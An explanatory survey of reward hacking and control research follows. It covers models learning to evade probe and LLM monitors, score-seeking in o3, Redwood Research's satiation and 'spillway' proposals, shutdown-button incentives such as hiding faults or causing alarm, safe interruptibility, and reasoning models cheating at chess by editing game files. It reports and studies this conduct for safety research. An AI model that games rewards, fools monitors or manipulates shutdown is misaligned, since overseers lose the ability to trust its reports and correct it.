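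In their own experiments, Wong and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on tasks with exploitable rewards, and penalised it when a monitor, either a probe or another language model, detected the exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would keep detecting exploits. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did as well as or better than real monitors that were equally or more accurate at the start, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. When the monitor was a probe, the model first found exploits that the probe already missed, and later its activations changed so that the probe missed more. Discarding the flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented the change in activations, but the model could still use the exploits that the probe already missed.

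Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes to reward a model for withdrawing or correcting its own false claims, but ran the probes on the activations of a frozen copy, which training couldn't alter. After 360 training steps, the probes could still identify successful corrections about as well as before, even from the trained model's activations. Prasad and colleagues add that this might not last with further training.

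The think win rate also relies on a frozen copy, so a model couldn't lower it by rearranging its own activations, but it could by changing its text. The score is an average over tokens, and in the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking text scores about 0.08 higher per token than non-thinking text. If a model followed its reasoning with an equally long passage of plain solution, the difference would fall to about 0.04, even though all the reasoning remained. A length penalty would discourage this padding, but the model could also learn to reason in the style of a textbook solution, which might be as probable under the frozen model after a non-thinking prompt as after a thinking one.

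One precaution is to use one measure in the reward and keep another out of training as a check, but this may help less than it seems to. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three others not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

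## Giving a score-seeking model its reward in advance

A model can gain by fooling any measure that goes into its reward. In 2026 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed that developers remove this incentive by promising a high score in advance to a model that would otherwise cheat to get one.

### Good work only where someone checks

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how current models write programs that just print the answers a test expects, or play down flaws in their own work. A model that seeks only a high score has no reason to be careful where the scoring is weak, so its work may be sound where people check it and flawed elsewhere. Redwood Research calls this "Potemkin work", after the sham villages of Russian legend. Such work is most worrying in AI safety research, where people find it hard to tell good research from bad.

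Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a small example from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research. They asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

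In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model increasingly followed conspicuous hints labelled "score" or "grade" during training, but ignored them when the label was negative, such as "cost" or "loss". This suggests that the score-seeking model may not have followed its hint just because it was conspicuous.

Højmark and colleagues also measured the tendency more systematically. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. If the first copy then writes compact loops in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 points. Over a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, this gap tended to grow, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another test,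 a model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on what the documents had taught it about the grader. (These versions had no safety training, so the released model may behave better.)

"Wanting" a score need mean no more than this: the model's behaviour changes with what it has learned about the grader.

### The argument for paying

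Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes this proposal. It starts from the premises that imperfect training gives some models preferences their developers never intended, and that some of these preferences take almost no resources to satisfy. If a model wants a high score from a grader, the developer can have the grader give it one. Even if the model wants training to reinforce its behaviour, the developer can run that training on a copy that it never deploys.

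According to the safety argument, a model that already gets nearly everything it wants has little to gain by undermining its developer's control, and the developer will stop giving it the reward if it catches the model doing so. The usefulness argument also assumes that the model's other motives are mostly good, because those motives determine how it works once its score no longer depends on the work, including where nobody can check. Redwood Research compares the desire for a high score to hunger, which isn't a moral motive but does little harm in people who have enough to eat.

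The premise about other motives is the hardest to establish. Redwood Research imagines a model whose misaligned motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy ones were satisfied, the ambitious ones would drive its behavior, though the model would still be wary of losing its reward. Redwood Research therefore advises against giving the reward in advance if doing so would strengthen such ambitions or make the model much less useful.

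The downsides of satisfying some preferences are too great. A model might want to disable its monitors, shape the models that do a company's most important work, or use its rewards to gain lasting power. Redwood Research also doesn't expect satisfying a model's preferences to restrain one vastly more capable than people. It would rather developers avoided unintended preferences altogether, and slowed down if necessary. The approach is meant for a model that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but does sloppy safety research because it is chasing a score.

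### How large a payment?

Redwood Research sizes the payment by offering the model a choice. The developer picks a typical task and a neutral outcome, such as the average reward from recent training. The model can then have either a guaranteed payment S or a gamble, with, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it likes best and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. The guarantee stands for cooperating, and the gamble for undermining control and risking discovery. The developer adjusts S until the model is indifferent:

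u(S) = 0.99 × u(best) + 0.01 × u(neutral)

Here u is how much the model values an outcome.

Suppose a model values reward in proportion to its size, the best reward is 1, and the neutral one is 0.2. If the alternative is a gamble with a 99% chance of the best reward and a 1% chance of the neutral one, the model turns down a guaranteed 0.95, accepts 0.999, and is indifferent at 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992. The developer can replace part of the guarantee with a bonus for good work. A bonus of 0.02 that the model expects to earn 60% of the time is worth 0.012, so the guarantee falls to 0.98. If the developer used an 80% gamble instead, the model would be indifferent at 0.84. That leaves more room for bonuses, but the model would then undermine control whenever it thought its chance of success was above 80%.

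Now suppose the model could tamper with its grader. Tampering earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0.2 if the developer catches it. The table assumes the model also gets 0.2 if the developer breaks the promise.

| What the model expects if it cooperates | Average reward | Tampering pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring, with a 60% chance of 1 and otherwise 0.2 | 0.68 | 60% |
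| The guarantee, fully believed | 0.992 | 99% |
| The guarantee, believed 90% | 0.913 | 89% |
| The guarantee, believed 50% | 0.596 | 49.5% |

So a believable promise deters tampering far better than ordinary scoring, but on these assumptions a promise the model only half believes does worse than ordinary scoring.

The method has three limitations. The gamble offers only outcomes that the developer is willing to grant, so it can't reveal a preference for anything bigger. A model may also respond sensibly to stated odds of 99% but still overrate its chances when the odds depend on its own skill. Finally, some preferences can't be tested in repeated trials, such as a preference for having its weights stored permanently, because the developer either stores them or doesn't.

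So far Redwood Research has reported only two informal trials, both of which asked Claude Opus 4.6 to explain the role of the Stamp Act in the American Revolution. The model could choose either $50 for charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of getting whatever it wanted most, up to a spending limit. In the first trial the limit was $50, so the guaranteed option was at least as good as the gamble, and the model reluctantly took it. In the second the limit was $60, and the model denied having such preferences and declined to choose. Redwood Research did not find a point at which the model was indifferent between the two options, and has not reported testing whether a payment sized this way changes how a model works.

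### A spillway for cheating

Giving a model its reward in advance can't stop it from cheating by reflex. Training may have taught it to end a difficult program early with a code that counts as success, without making it want a high score in general. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposes deliberately training in a harmless desire for score, which would account for most of the model's cheating and which the developer could satisfy later. The term "spillway" comes from the channels that let excess water past a dam safely.

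The model's wish for a high score should cover only the current task and only scoring rules the developer has approved. The wish should be stable over time and limited to a maximum score of 1, and the model should believe what the developer tells it about scoring. The score is whatever the rule would give the work, even if nobody records it, just as a student can be proud of an essay that deserved an A even if the teacher gave it a B. The developer can therefore satisfy the wish just by telling the model how its work is scored.

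The developer first teaches the model about the spillway motive through documents and examples. If the model then cheats successfully during reinforcement learning, training should strengthen this motive instead of a broader dishonesty. Once the model is in use, the developer tells it that its score is already 1.

In one early experiment, described in *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 93 programming problems. Each problem had one test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed that test. The prompt showed all the tests, so the model could get full marks by copying the expected answers into its program. Before this, they had trained the model on invented documents about "PRISM-4", an assistant with a spillway motive, and on 200 examples in which PRISM-4 cheats because its wish for score is unsatisfied.

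The researchers compared the spillway approach with inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable there, in the hope that it won't cheat elsewhere. They tested each version on 10 new problems and told the spillway versions that their score was already 1.

| Method | Cheating in the test |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and examples | about 10% |
| Spillway documents only | about 100% |
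| Best general permission to cheat | about 50% |
| Permission that named the exact cheat | about 0% |

The models with permission to cheat had no preparatory training, so the comparison is uneven. A developer who can name the exact cheat could probably detect and filter it out. But the spillway examples had a similar advantage, because they showed the same kind of cheating that the later training rewarded.

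The model may have learned to cheat after one prompt and not the other, in which case the 10% would not show a satisfied wish. The prompt used the word "unsatiated" in training and "satiated" in the test. Readers who commented on *Early-stage empirical work on spillway motivations* asked for a test in which the two prompts differ by only a few words, and for a version with the examples but without the documents.

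One of the researchers' findings supports this doubt. On simple problems with correct tests, the unsatiated model still cheated, although an honest solution would have earned the full score. It had apparently learned to cheat when unsatiated, which isn't the same as learning to seek a high score. The researchers attribute this to the training examples, which never showed an unsatiated model working honestly. Because every training problem was faulty, the experiment also couldn't show whether a satiated model remains useful.

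### Can a model have enough?

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that it probably can't. A person wants only so much oxygen but may never stop wanting to improve the world, and so may never be satisfied overall. One limitless goal is enough to keep an AI from being satisfied. A limited goal can have the same effect if the AI can never be certain it has achieved it, since it can always use more resources to make sure.

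This argument is about superintelligence, and Redwood Research largely concedes it there. For weaker systems, it replies that a model with a limitless goal still has to weigh a risky bid for power against losing a reliable reward. That holds only if the reward matters enough to the model compared with the limitless goal, and the indifference test can't measure that goal.

A more ordinary problem is that a satisfied model might stop trying. Wanting a high score may be what keeps a model working after its program has failed the tests ten times. The model may also have learned to use some skills only to get a high score. Redwood Research suggests measuring any loss of usefulness and correcting it with a little extra training, but admits that this training could leave the model no longer satisfied by rewards that are easy to provide.

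*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how badly this can go, though it studied small agents rather than language models. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, they earned up to 0.75 per attempt for relieving three simulated needs. Some agents also had an action that relieved all three needs at once. Only 2 of 80 training runs with that action solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

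The agents gave up on the task even though completing it would have earned more reward. They collected about 0.7 per attempt, while the best routes used the action once or twice, reached the goal and earned at least 1.46. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action restored success in all 20 runs. These agents had the easy reward from the start and never learned the task, whereas Redwood Research would give the reward to a model that already has its skills. The result is more of a warning about the extra training, if the model receives almost its full reward throughout.

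The model may also doubt the promise, with good reason, because developers control much of what it learns and often test it with invented situations. Redwood Research responds by keeping every promise, even in experiments, which is why it donated the $55 that Claude had chosen. The spillway proposal would go further and train the model to believe its developer, which would make promises effective even when they are false.

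If a model's choices determine how much reward it is guaranteed, it could also bargain for more by refusing guarantees it would really accept. A model that cares only about the current task gains nothing from raising later rewards, and if the reward is a score capped at 1, the developer loses little when a model holds out. The developer would lose more if the reward were money or computing time. A rival could also outbid the developer, since a model that is easy for its developer to satisfy is easy for anyone else to satisfy. Giving the model its reward in advance reduces what a rival can add, and the spillway design is meant to make the model ignore scores offered by anyone else.

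The objection specific to the spillway is that training a model to want a high score may strengthen that desire until it crowds out better motives. Redwood Research accepts that this could happen, and adds that the model might cheat earlier and more often in training and get better at planning how to cheat. It proposes the spillway as a backup for developers who can't be confident of producing a well-aligned model by other means. Højmark and colleagues' results give some support to having such a backup, because o3 became more sensitive to the grader without anyone intending it. It is unknown whether training in this sensitivity deliberately would be safer than letting it develop by accident.

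### Paid regardless, or paid for a behaviour

A model that receives a reward of 1 whatever it does gains nothing by faking evidence of its behaviour. A reward for a target behaviour depends on evidence of that behaviour, such as a clean urine sample in a voucher programme or the "non-thinking" label on an answer. A person or model can then earn the same reward by producing the evidence without the behaviour, often with less effort.

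The drawback is that an unconditional reward provides no training signal, because it cancels out when GRPO compares the answers in a group. It can affect only a model that already seeks the reward and expects to receive it.

Redwood Research's payment isn't strictly unconditional, since it stops if the developer catches the model undermining control. A dishonest model therefore gains by hiding what it did. If the payment is worth 0.992 and the neutral outcome 0.2, cutting the risk of discovery from 30% to 10% is worth 0.2 × (0.992 − 0.2), or about 0.16. An honest model normally has no such incentive, but it too has a reason to look harmless if the monitor raises false alarms. A footnote to the spillway proposal warns that paying only for harmless behaviour may teach the model to make its actions look harmless. Yet the proposal's own sample prompt guarantees the score only if the model "faithfully"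 attempts its tasks, and then describes the guarantee as unconditional.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar choice in training an image generator. When a detector finds a known exploit in an image, the training program cancels any positive reward for how much people would like the image. A reward of 0.8 becomes 0, while a reward of −0.3 stays as it is. An image without the exploit earns no bonus, so the model can't gain reward just by passing the check. It can still gain from an exploit that the detector misses, because the image keeps its full 0.8.

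## Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent can't game a reward that it receives whatever it does, but it can't learn from that reward either. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a bonus that guides learning without giving the agent a reason to pursue the bonus for its own sake. This avoids a problem with the most obvious way of rewarding a switch, which is that the agent can switch just to collect the reward.

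### A bonus for going in circles

Suppose an agent starts a job in habit mode. It can finish immediately for a reward of 6, or spend one step switching to deliberation and then finish for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, deliberating first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is better. The agent can also switch back to habit, which takes another step and earns nothing.

To help the agent discover the better plan, the designer adds 3 points every time it enters deliberation. Deliberating and then finishing is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. But the agent could also switch back and forth and never finish. It would collect 3 points every second step, each payment worth 0.81 times the one before:

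3 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.81² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) = 15.8

The best policy is now to keep switching and leave the job undone.

Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998 when they trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 lecture on a paper by Ng and colleagues, gives a simpler version. The cyclist loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. The cyclist then gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 point from each pair. Without discounting, it can earn more than any reward at the goal by riding back and forth for long enough.

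### Paying for the difference

The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to base the added reward on how the potential changes:

added reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

In the job example, let the potential be 3 in deliberation, 0 in habit mode and 0 once the job is finished. Entering deliberation adds a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Leaving it adds a reward of −3, whether the agent goes back to habit or finishes the job. If the agent leaves one step after entering, that −3 is discounted to 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, so the added rewards for the round trip sum to zero.

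| Plan | Task reward only | With 3 points per entry | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish from habit | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Deliberate, then finish | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Switch back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

The same cancellation happens on any path. Call the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step is discounted by γ, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. Every later potential cancels in the same way except the last, which discounting shrinks towards zero. The total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

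For a single action, the result is

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any state, the bonus lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the equation holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Since the two rewards rank all policies identically, they are also one of the rare pairs that are unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

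Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus based on these transitions is safe in every task, though some are safe in particular tasks. In the example, a flat bonus of 2 would make deliberating and finishing worth 11 and switching forever worth 10.5. But if the deliberate plan earned 8 at the end instead of 10, it would be worth 9.2, and switching forever would be the better policy.

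The subtraction on the final step is easy to forget, and leaving it out can bring the problem back. Suppose finishing from habit also gave a reward of 10, so that deliberating only wasted a step. If the program adds 2.7 for entering deliberation but doesn't subtract the 3 at the end, the slower plan is worth 2.7 + 9 = 11.7, more than the 10 from the faster plan.

### A head start that fades

A potential can still make learning much faster. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with the potentials as its stored values. In the example, the bonus is equivalent to starting with a value of 3 for each action in deliberation and 0 for each action in habit mode, then correcting these guesses through experience.

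The most helpful guess is the true value of each state, which is 9 in habit mode and 10 in deliberation. With these potentials, entering deliberation earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and finishing from there earns 10 − 10 = 0. Finishing from habit earns 6 − 9 = −3, and switching back to habit earns −1.9. Every mistake now brings an immediate penalty, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead.

But a potential can't make an agent prefer deliberation permanently. Suppose habit improves and finishing from habit earns 9.5. The best policy is then to finish at once, and no choice of potentials will change that. An agent that starts out deliberating because of the bonus will stop once it has learned enough.

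A designer might want deliberation anyway, for example so that people can read the agent's reasoning, but that preference has to go into the objective. If the designer adds 1 point for finishing in deliberation, that plan is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which is more than the 9.5 for finishing from habit. The agent can get this point only once, so it gains nothing by going in circles. However, the designer has to know which mode the agent used. If the agent can finish from habit under the label "deliberation", it gets 10.5, which is more than either correctly labelled plan.

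A potential attached to the label would not reward false labeling, because any reward the agent gained from a false label would later be subtracted. The same cancellation prevents a potential from making the agent prefer one mode. The bonuses for non-thinking answers in AdaptThink, AutoThink and Thinkless don't cancel, so they can change which mode a model prefers, but they can also reward a false label.

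Potentials would not even speed up learning in those systems, because GRPO normally gives a whole answer one score. If a model earned 3 points for opening with a label and lost 3 at the end, the answer's total would be the same as without the potential, so training would be unchanged.

### Using plans to train habits

The true value of each state makes the best potential, but an agent that already knew it would have little left to learn. In *Shaping Model-Free Habits with Model-Based Goals*, Krueger and Griffiths (2018) instead use the agent's model-based system to estimate the values. Its model-free learner then receives potential-based rewards calculated from those estimates.

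The test used a maze of 121 cells, 50 of them walls. The learner starts in one corner and earns 1 point for reaching the opposite corner, 24 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95, a cell d steps from the goal has a value of 0.95^d. From a cell five steps away, the added reward is 0.95 × 0.95⁴ − 0.95⁵ = 0 for a step towards the goal and 0.95 × 0.95⁶ − 0.95⁵ = −0.075 for a step away. An ordinary model-free learner would get no feedback until it reached the goal.

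The model-based system starts with rough values and improves them in sweeps, recalculating every cell's value from those of its neighbours. Each sweep carries information about the goal one step further from it. After 24 sweeps the information reaches the start, and the learner can then find the shortest path on its first attempt. Fewer sweeps take less computation but give less accurate rewards, so learning is slower. Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so a rough estimate can't make the learner permanently prefer a wrong route.

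Krueger and Griffiths compared their method with Dyna, an older way of combining the two systems. After each real step, Dyna replays remembered steps so the model-free learner can practise on them. Each replayed step is about a hundred times quicker than a sweep, but Dyna needs many more of them. Over 50 attempts in the maze, averaged across 100 simulations, the new method took fewer steps and less computing time than Dyna. It also did better in a second task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top. In that task, the values settled after 48 sweeps.

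This comparison favours the new method, because it starts with a complete model of the maze while Dyna has to build one from experience. Krueger and Griffiths say that their method suits agents that already have a model, and report that giving Dyna the model in advance made it slower. They also found that their method beat a more efficient version of Dyna. Still, after 24 sweeps the model-based system has found the best step from every cell on the way and could direct the agent without trained habits. Training the habits is worthwhile only if the agent will later need to act without planning.

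Krueger and Griffiths suggest that some emotions train people's habits in this way. For example, someone on a diet might take a piece of pie at a buffet, enjoy it and then feel guilty. The guilt would be a negative reward that her planning system produces to correct her habit.

If the rewards that train her habits include the later effects of the pie, guilt that acts as a potential could help her learn about those effects sooner. If they include only the taste, the pie is the best choice by those rewards, and by the theorem a potential can't change that. To make another choice best, guilt would have to be a lasting penalty. She could then avoid the penalty without changing her diet, perhaps by persuading herself that the slice was small.

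They also describe temptation bundling, in which someone who dislikes exercise watches a favourite programme on the treadmill. The enjoyment of the programme is a reward that doesn't cancel out, so it can make exercise the better choice. This works only if the person saves the programme for the treadmill.

### A switch that someone else controls

In these examples, the agent chooses its own mode. If a person controls the switch, the agent may instead try to influence that person. AI safety researchers have studied this mainly using a shutdown button, which switches an agent from its normal work to shutting down safely.

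In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) use a model in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives the value of its normal work if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that the agent will give up some value to prevent a press if the reward is too low, and to cause one if the reward is too high.

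The table below gives an invented example. Hiding faults or causing alarm makes the agent's work slightly less valuable but changes the chance of a press.

| First action | Value of the work | Chance of a press | Total, shutdown pays 2 | Total, shutdown pays 10 | Total, shutdown pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 10 | 40% | 6.8 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Hide faults | 9 | 10% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
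| Cause alarm | 9 | 90% | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a payoff of 2, the agent does best by hiding its faults. With a payoff of 20, it does best by alarming its programmers, and Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to get shut down. The agent works openly only with the middle payoff, which equals the most it could earn by working.

A fixed payoff may not stay right for long. If a setback halves the value of the work, a payoff of 10 gives the agent 7 for working openly and 9.45 for causing alarm.

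### Compensation at the moment of the switch

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a payment that adjusts to the agent's situation. When the switch happens, the agent receives

compensation = value expected without the switch − value expected with it

If the agent expects 10 from its current task and 3 from the new one, it receives an added reward of 7 when it switches. If a setback reduces what it expects from the current task to 5, the added reward is 2. The switch leaves its expected total unchanged in both cases, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent one. Designers can set this up without understanding the agent's goals, as long as they can alter how it calculates value.

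Armstrong's example is an AI wired to explosives. If it is indifferent to whether they go off, it has no reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving, and its keepers can still destroy it. He recommends linking the detonation to a chance event such as a quantum measurement, because the agent can't change the odds of such an event and will never conclude that it is impossible. If the agent did conclude that, the calculation could divide by zero.

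Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) work through a milder case in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot correctly guesses from a visitor's appearance whether they are an adult two times in three. Staff check 1% of visitors, and the robot loses 1 point for each mistake they find. It earns 1 point for each drink sold to someone with a wristband.

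The robot expects 0.497 points per visitor if it goes by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. To prevent this, the designer treats selling drinks as a new task and subtracts the reward expected from that task at the moment the robot switches to it. Extra wristbands now gain the robot nothing. It expects to lose 0.0033 points if it goes by appearance and 0.005 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it goes by appearance. It still sells drinks properly afterwards, because nothing it does then can change the deduction.

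### What an indifferent agent neglects

An agent that gains nothing from a switch also has no reason to keep the button working. If it expects a reward of 10 whether or not anyone can press the button, and maintaining the button reduces that reward by 0.01, it does better by letting the button break. Soares and colleagues also want any successor an agent builds to obey the button, but adding a button takes effort that an indifferent agent has no reason to make.

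Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three requirements for a good switch: the agent must not try to prevent the button from being pressed, must not try to cause a press, and must want to preserve the button and the behaviour it triggers. Compensation addresses the first two requirements but not the third. Arbital describes the whole problem as open.

Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that an agent could also delete the compensation itself without losing any expected reward. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value of the new task, so that the agent gains slightly by keeping the arrangement. If the new task is worth 3 and the designer deducts only 99% of that, a switch leaves the agent 0.03 better off. But an agent that can influence the switch then has a slight reason to cause one.

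The effect of a compensating reward also depends on when it is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that gives an agent a reward for shutting down, equal to what it would otherwise expect to earn from the state where someone can press the button. The agent is then indifferent to shutdown in that state, but it may still avoid getting there. If it expects a reward of 8 from that state and 9 from a detour around it, it takes the detour.

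Indifferent agents don't prepare for a switch, either. Suppose an agent could spend one minute writing notes that would save it an hour if someone gave it a new task. Without the notes, the new task would be worth less, but the compensation would make up the difference. The agent would spend the minute and gain nothing, so it wouldn't write the notes. This could be a nuisance for a person who wants to move an agent smoothly from habit to deliberation, because the agent wouldn't collect information that it needs only for deliberating.

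Armstrong expects an indifferent agent that can rewrite itself to remain indifferent unless it has a special reason to change, such as a threat from someone who destroys indifferent agents. But he warns that this is not guaranteed, and that the agent might undermine the arrangement in other ways.

### Interruptions that don't affect learning

Compensation requires an estimate of what the agent would have earned. Some learners don't need it because their learning method already ignores interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay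 indoors.

A person's intervention can be treated as a change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The robot then follows a different policy during the interruption, as if it had chosen those actions itself. Whether it learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its stored values.

Q-learning and Sarsa are both model-free. After each action, they combine the reward with the value of the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, and Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next.

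In an example from the paper, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action earns 0.9 each time and never leads to an interruption. The risky action earns 1 each time, but leads to a state where, at least half the time, the operator forces the agent to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the risky action is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the safe one 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

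Suppose the agent takes the risky action and the operator interrupts it. In the new state, the best action has a stored value of 2 and the forced one has a value of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The two methods then estimate the value of the risky action as follows:

Q-learning: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

Q-learning learns that the forced action is poor but never uses that value to evaluate the earlier choice, so it still prefers the risky action, as it would without interruptions. With interruptions half the time, Sarsa's estimates average 1.75, which is below 1.8, so it learns to stay where the operator won't interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong correct this in Safe Sarsa, which replaces the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

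Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it couldn't do if the operator always interrupted it in the same place. They therefore let some interruptions fail at first and gradually raise the success rate towards 100%. They also prove a somewhat weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so safe interruption isn't limited to simple habit learners.

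They leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, without storing values. GRPO is one of these methods, so the proof doesn't cover language models trained with it. The proof also doesn't cover scheduled interruptions, such as one every night at 2 a.m. The operator would want the agent to prepare for those, and an agent that ignores interruptions won't.

### Would a planner or a habit learner game the switch?

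A habit learner has to find an exploit by chance before it can learn to repeat it. If an exploit takes five particular actions in a row, and the agent picks each from four options at random, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. With ten actions, it will succeed about once in a million. A planner with an accurate model of the switch could find either exploit without trying it first.

For the same reason, penalties may work badly on planners. Soares and colleagues argue that if an agent can gain by deceiving its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, when it would be better to build a toaster that doesn't overheat.

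But whether a planner uses an exploit it can foresee depends on how it judges the futures it predicts (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*). Suppose an agent earns 1 point per finished job and could rewrite its reward function to give 100 points for doing nothing. A planner that maximises whatever reward it will receive makes the change. A planner that judges every plan by its present reward function gives a future with no finished jobs a value of 0, so it leaves the function alone. It could still gain by feeding that function false information, for example by making an unfinished job look finished.

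Steven Byrnes makes a related argument in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He expects a brain-like planner to choose plans that appeal to it now, given what it has already learned to value. A person can believe that an addictive drug would feel wonderful and still not want to try it, though trying it might change what she wants. A planner could therefore avoid an exploit because it foresees that the exploit would change what it wants, whereas a habit learner would learn to repeat the exploit the first time it came across it.

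Planning makes exploits easier to find, but whether a planner uses them depends on what it values. If training has taught it to value the score itself, as seems to have happened in some of the models that Højmark and colleagues tested, judging plans by its current values gives no protection against exploits.

Tests of language models fit this picture, though they don't isolate planning. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to cheat unprompted, for example by changing the file that stored the position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

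The reasoning models also had different training, which may have rewarded them for solving problems by any available means. That training, rather than reasoning before they act, could be why they cheat more.

Models can also learn to game a reward without working out the exploit in advance. Llama 3.3 70B, which learned to cheat in the spillway experiments, isn't a reasoning model. In Gan and colleagues' model without a length limit, mislabelled responses went from rare to dominant during training, which is roughly what one would expect if training had reinforced an exploit the model first found by chance. The exploit was also short, since the model only had to open with the right token and then reason as usual.

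A better comparison would test one hybrid model on the same tasks with thinking on and off, before and after training on an exploitable reward. If planning mainly helps a model find exploits, thinking should make the most difference before training, when the model hasn't yet learned any. The researchers would have to check that the model wasn't thinking in the runs with thinking off, because training can make it start again.
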